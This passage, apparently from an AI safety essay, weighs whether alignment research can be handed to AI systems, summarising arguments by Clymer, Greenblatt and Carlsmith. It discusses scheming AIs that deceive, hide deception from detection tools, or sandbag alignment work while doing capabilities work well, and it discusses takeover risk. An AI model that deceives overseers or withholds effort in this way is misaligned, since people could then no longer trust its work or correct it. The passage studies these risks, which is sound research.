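One of Clymer's critics argued that a company that finds deception in its model should stop, because training the deception away would mostly produce a better deceiver. Clymer proposed training against one detection tool and keeping a second one separate to check whether the deception had gone. The critic doubted that researchers would know whether it had gone or was just better hidden. Researchers can test Clymer's method now on models too weak to do much harm, but success there wouldn't show that it works on a model clever enough to evade both tools.

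How much good everyday behaviour reduces the risk depends on how careful the company is. Greenblatt thinks that on the current course, somewhat more of the danger comes from AIs that lack the alignment, wisdom or skill for the job than from schemers. If a company tried hard and had months to spare, he thinks schemers would account for most of the remaining danger. Good everyday behaviour would therefore remove much of the risk for a careless company, but a careful company would still have to find out whether the behaviour was genuine.

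### Is alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research?

Some people reject the premise of all three proposals because they think AIs will be able to speed up capabilities research long before anyone can rely on them for alignment research. Others would give AIs they don't trust only limited jobs, under safeguards meant to stop them from doing serious harm.

Besides the difficulty of checking conceptual work, Carlsmith gives several reasons why alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research. Mistakes in alignment research can do more harm, because a company may not get a second chance. The field is young, so there are few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to grade new work. A scheming AI might also do capabilities research well but withhold its best alignment ideas, so good results in one field would be weak evidence of good work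 in the other.

Commercial pressure is likely to widen the gap, since companies have the most reason to fix the faults that hold back their own AI research. Greenblatt sees no similar short-term incentive to make AIs wise about questions that take years to answer, or to get rid of AIs that scheme.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Experimental alignment research has advantages that most sciences lack. Researchers can look inside the models they study, repeat experiments at computer speed, and often use far less computing power than capabilities research does. Carlsmith adds that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments, and that in 2025 he already found AIs better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates. Greenblatt expects the importance of thinking time relative to computing power to be greater for making AIs trustworthy than for making them capable. If so,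 safety should benefit especially from a large supply of AI workers, as long as they do honest work.

A more extreme view is that any AI able to do serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default, because such work requires it to reflect on what it really wants. Carlsmith observes that this view makes a strong prediction about which kinds of science harmless AIs will be able to do. AI has since disproved Erdős's conjecture, apparently without scheming, which is some evidence against this view. But mathematics may not require the kind of long-term planning the argument is about.

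On balance, the evidence from 2026 supports a moderate version of the claim. Agents have done well on alignment problems where progress is easy to measure and badly on open-ended questions. Capabilities research has more of these measurable problems, so it is likely to speed up sooner. A company therefore can't assume that alignment research will keep up, although the evidence doesn't rule out automating it.

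### Slowing down so that people can do the work

If capabilities are likely to pull ahead and tests can't show that AIs are ready, the obvious alternative is to slow down. People could then do the hard-to-check research themselves and use AIs only for work they can verify. Carlsmith describes options ranging from a pause of some years to giving up on superintelligence altogether. With a long enough pause, people might find ways to enhance human researchers, for instance with brain-computer interfaces. He also considers using AI to speed up the development of human brain emulation, which could produce fast researchers with human values and might need a shorter pause.

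This plan is attractive because it relies on the fewest guesses about AI behaviour. It doesn't require anyone to know whether a basin exists, or whether a model's good conduct in tests is genuine. People also have more experience catching one another's mistakes than catching an AI's.

A long slowdown would probably require rival companies and governments to agree, and Carlsmith doubts that they will for long enough. Researchers would also need more than time to work out which conceptual arguments are correct. Greenblatt points out that if disagreement among experts is a reason not to trust AIs as capable as those experts, it is equally a reason to doubt that human researchers would succeed.

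Carlsmith goes further and argues that if people could build a safe superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an AI that safely does alignment research, since that is no harder. This indirect route would probably also be faster. The argument holds for what people can build, but it doesn't show that they would know when they had succeeded. A company in a hurry could mistake an AI that only looks trustworthy for one that is, and fail where a more patient company could have succeeded.

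Slowing down and automating research can be combined. Greenblatt writes that more time would be highly preferable to a rushed handover. He expects the testing he describes to be a "huge mess" if a company has to do it in a few months, and much easier with a few years. With only a little time to spare, he would use most of it at the highest level of capability that people can still keep fairly safe, since AIs at that level are the most useful and the most like the ones that will take over the research. With about ten years, he would spread the time out. With decades, he would immediately slow everything down or pause.

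He doesn't want a company to put off the handover while making its AIs more capable. People would then be supervising systems that were steadily more likely to scheme and harder to understand. The delay could still feel cautious, because handing over sounds more frightening than training another model.

What counts as ready also depends on the time available. Greenblatt would compare a handover with the alternatives, and he might accept a handover that was very likely to go wrong if a less careful rival was about to take the lead. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* argues that it could be right to give up control despite a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if every other option is worse. This reasoning is consistent, but it would let a company under enough pressure declare almost any AI ready. With a slowdown, the company could hold the AIs to a fixed standard and wait if they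 don't meet it.

A company might not want to wait even if it could. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no takeover risk. Such leaders could ignore their AIs' advice to slow down, or order the AIs to proceed at nearly full speed. AIs honest enough to be trusted with alignment research would probably also say when the company had been reckless. Greenblatt worries that this would give the company a reason to train the honesty out of them.
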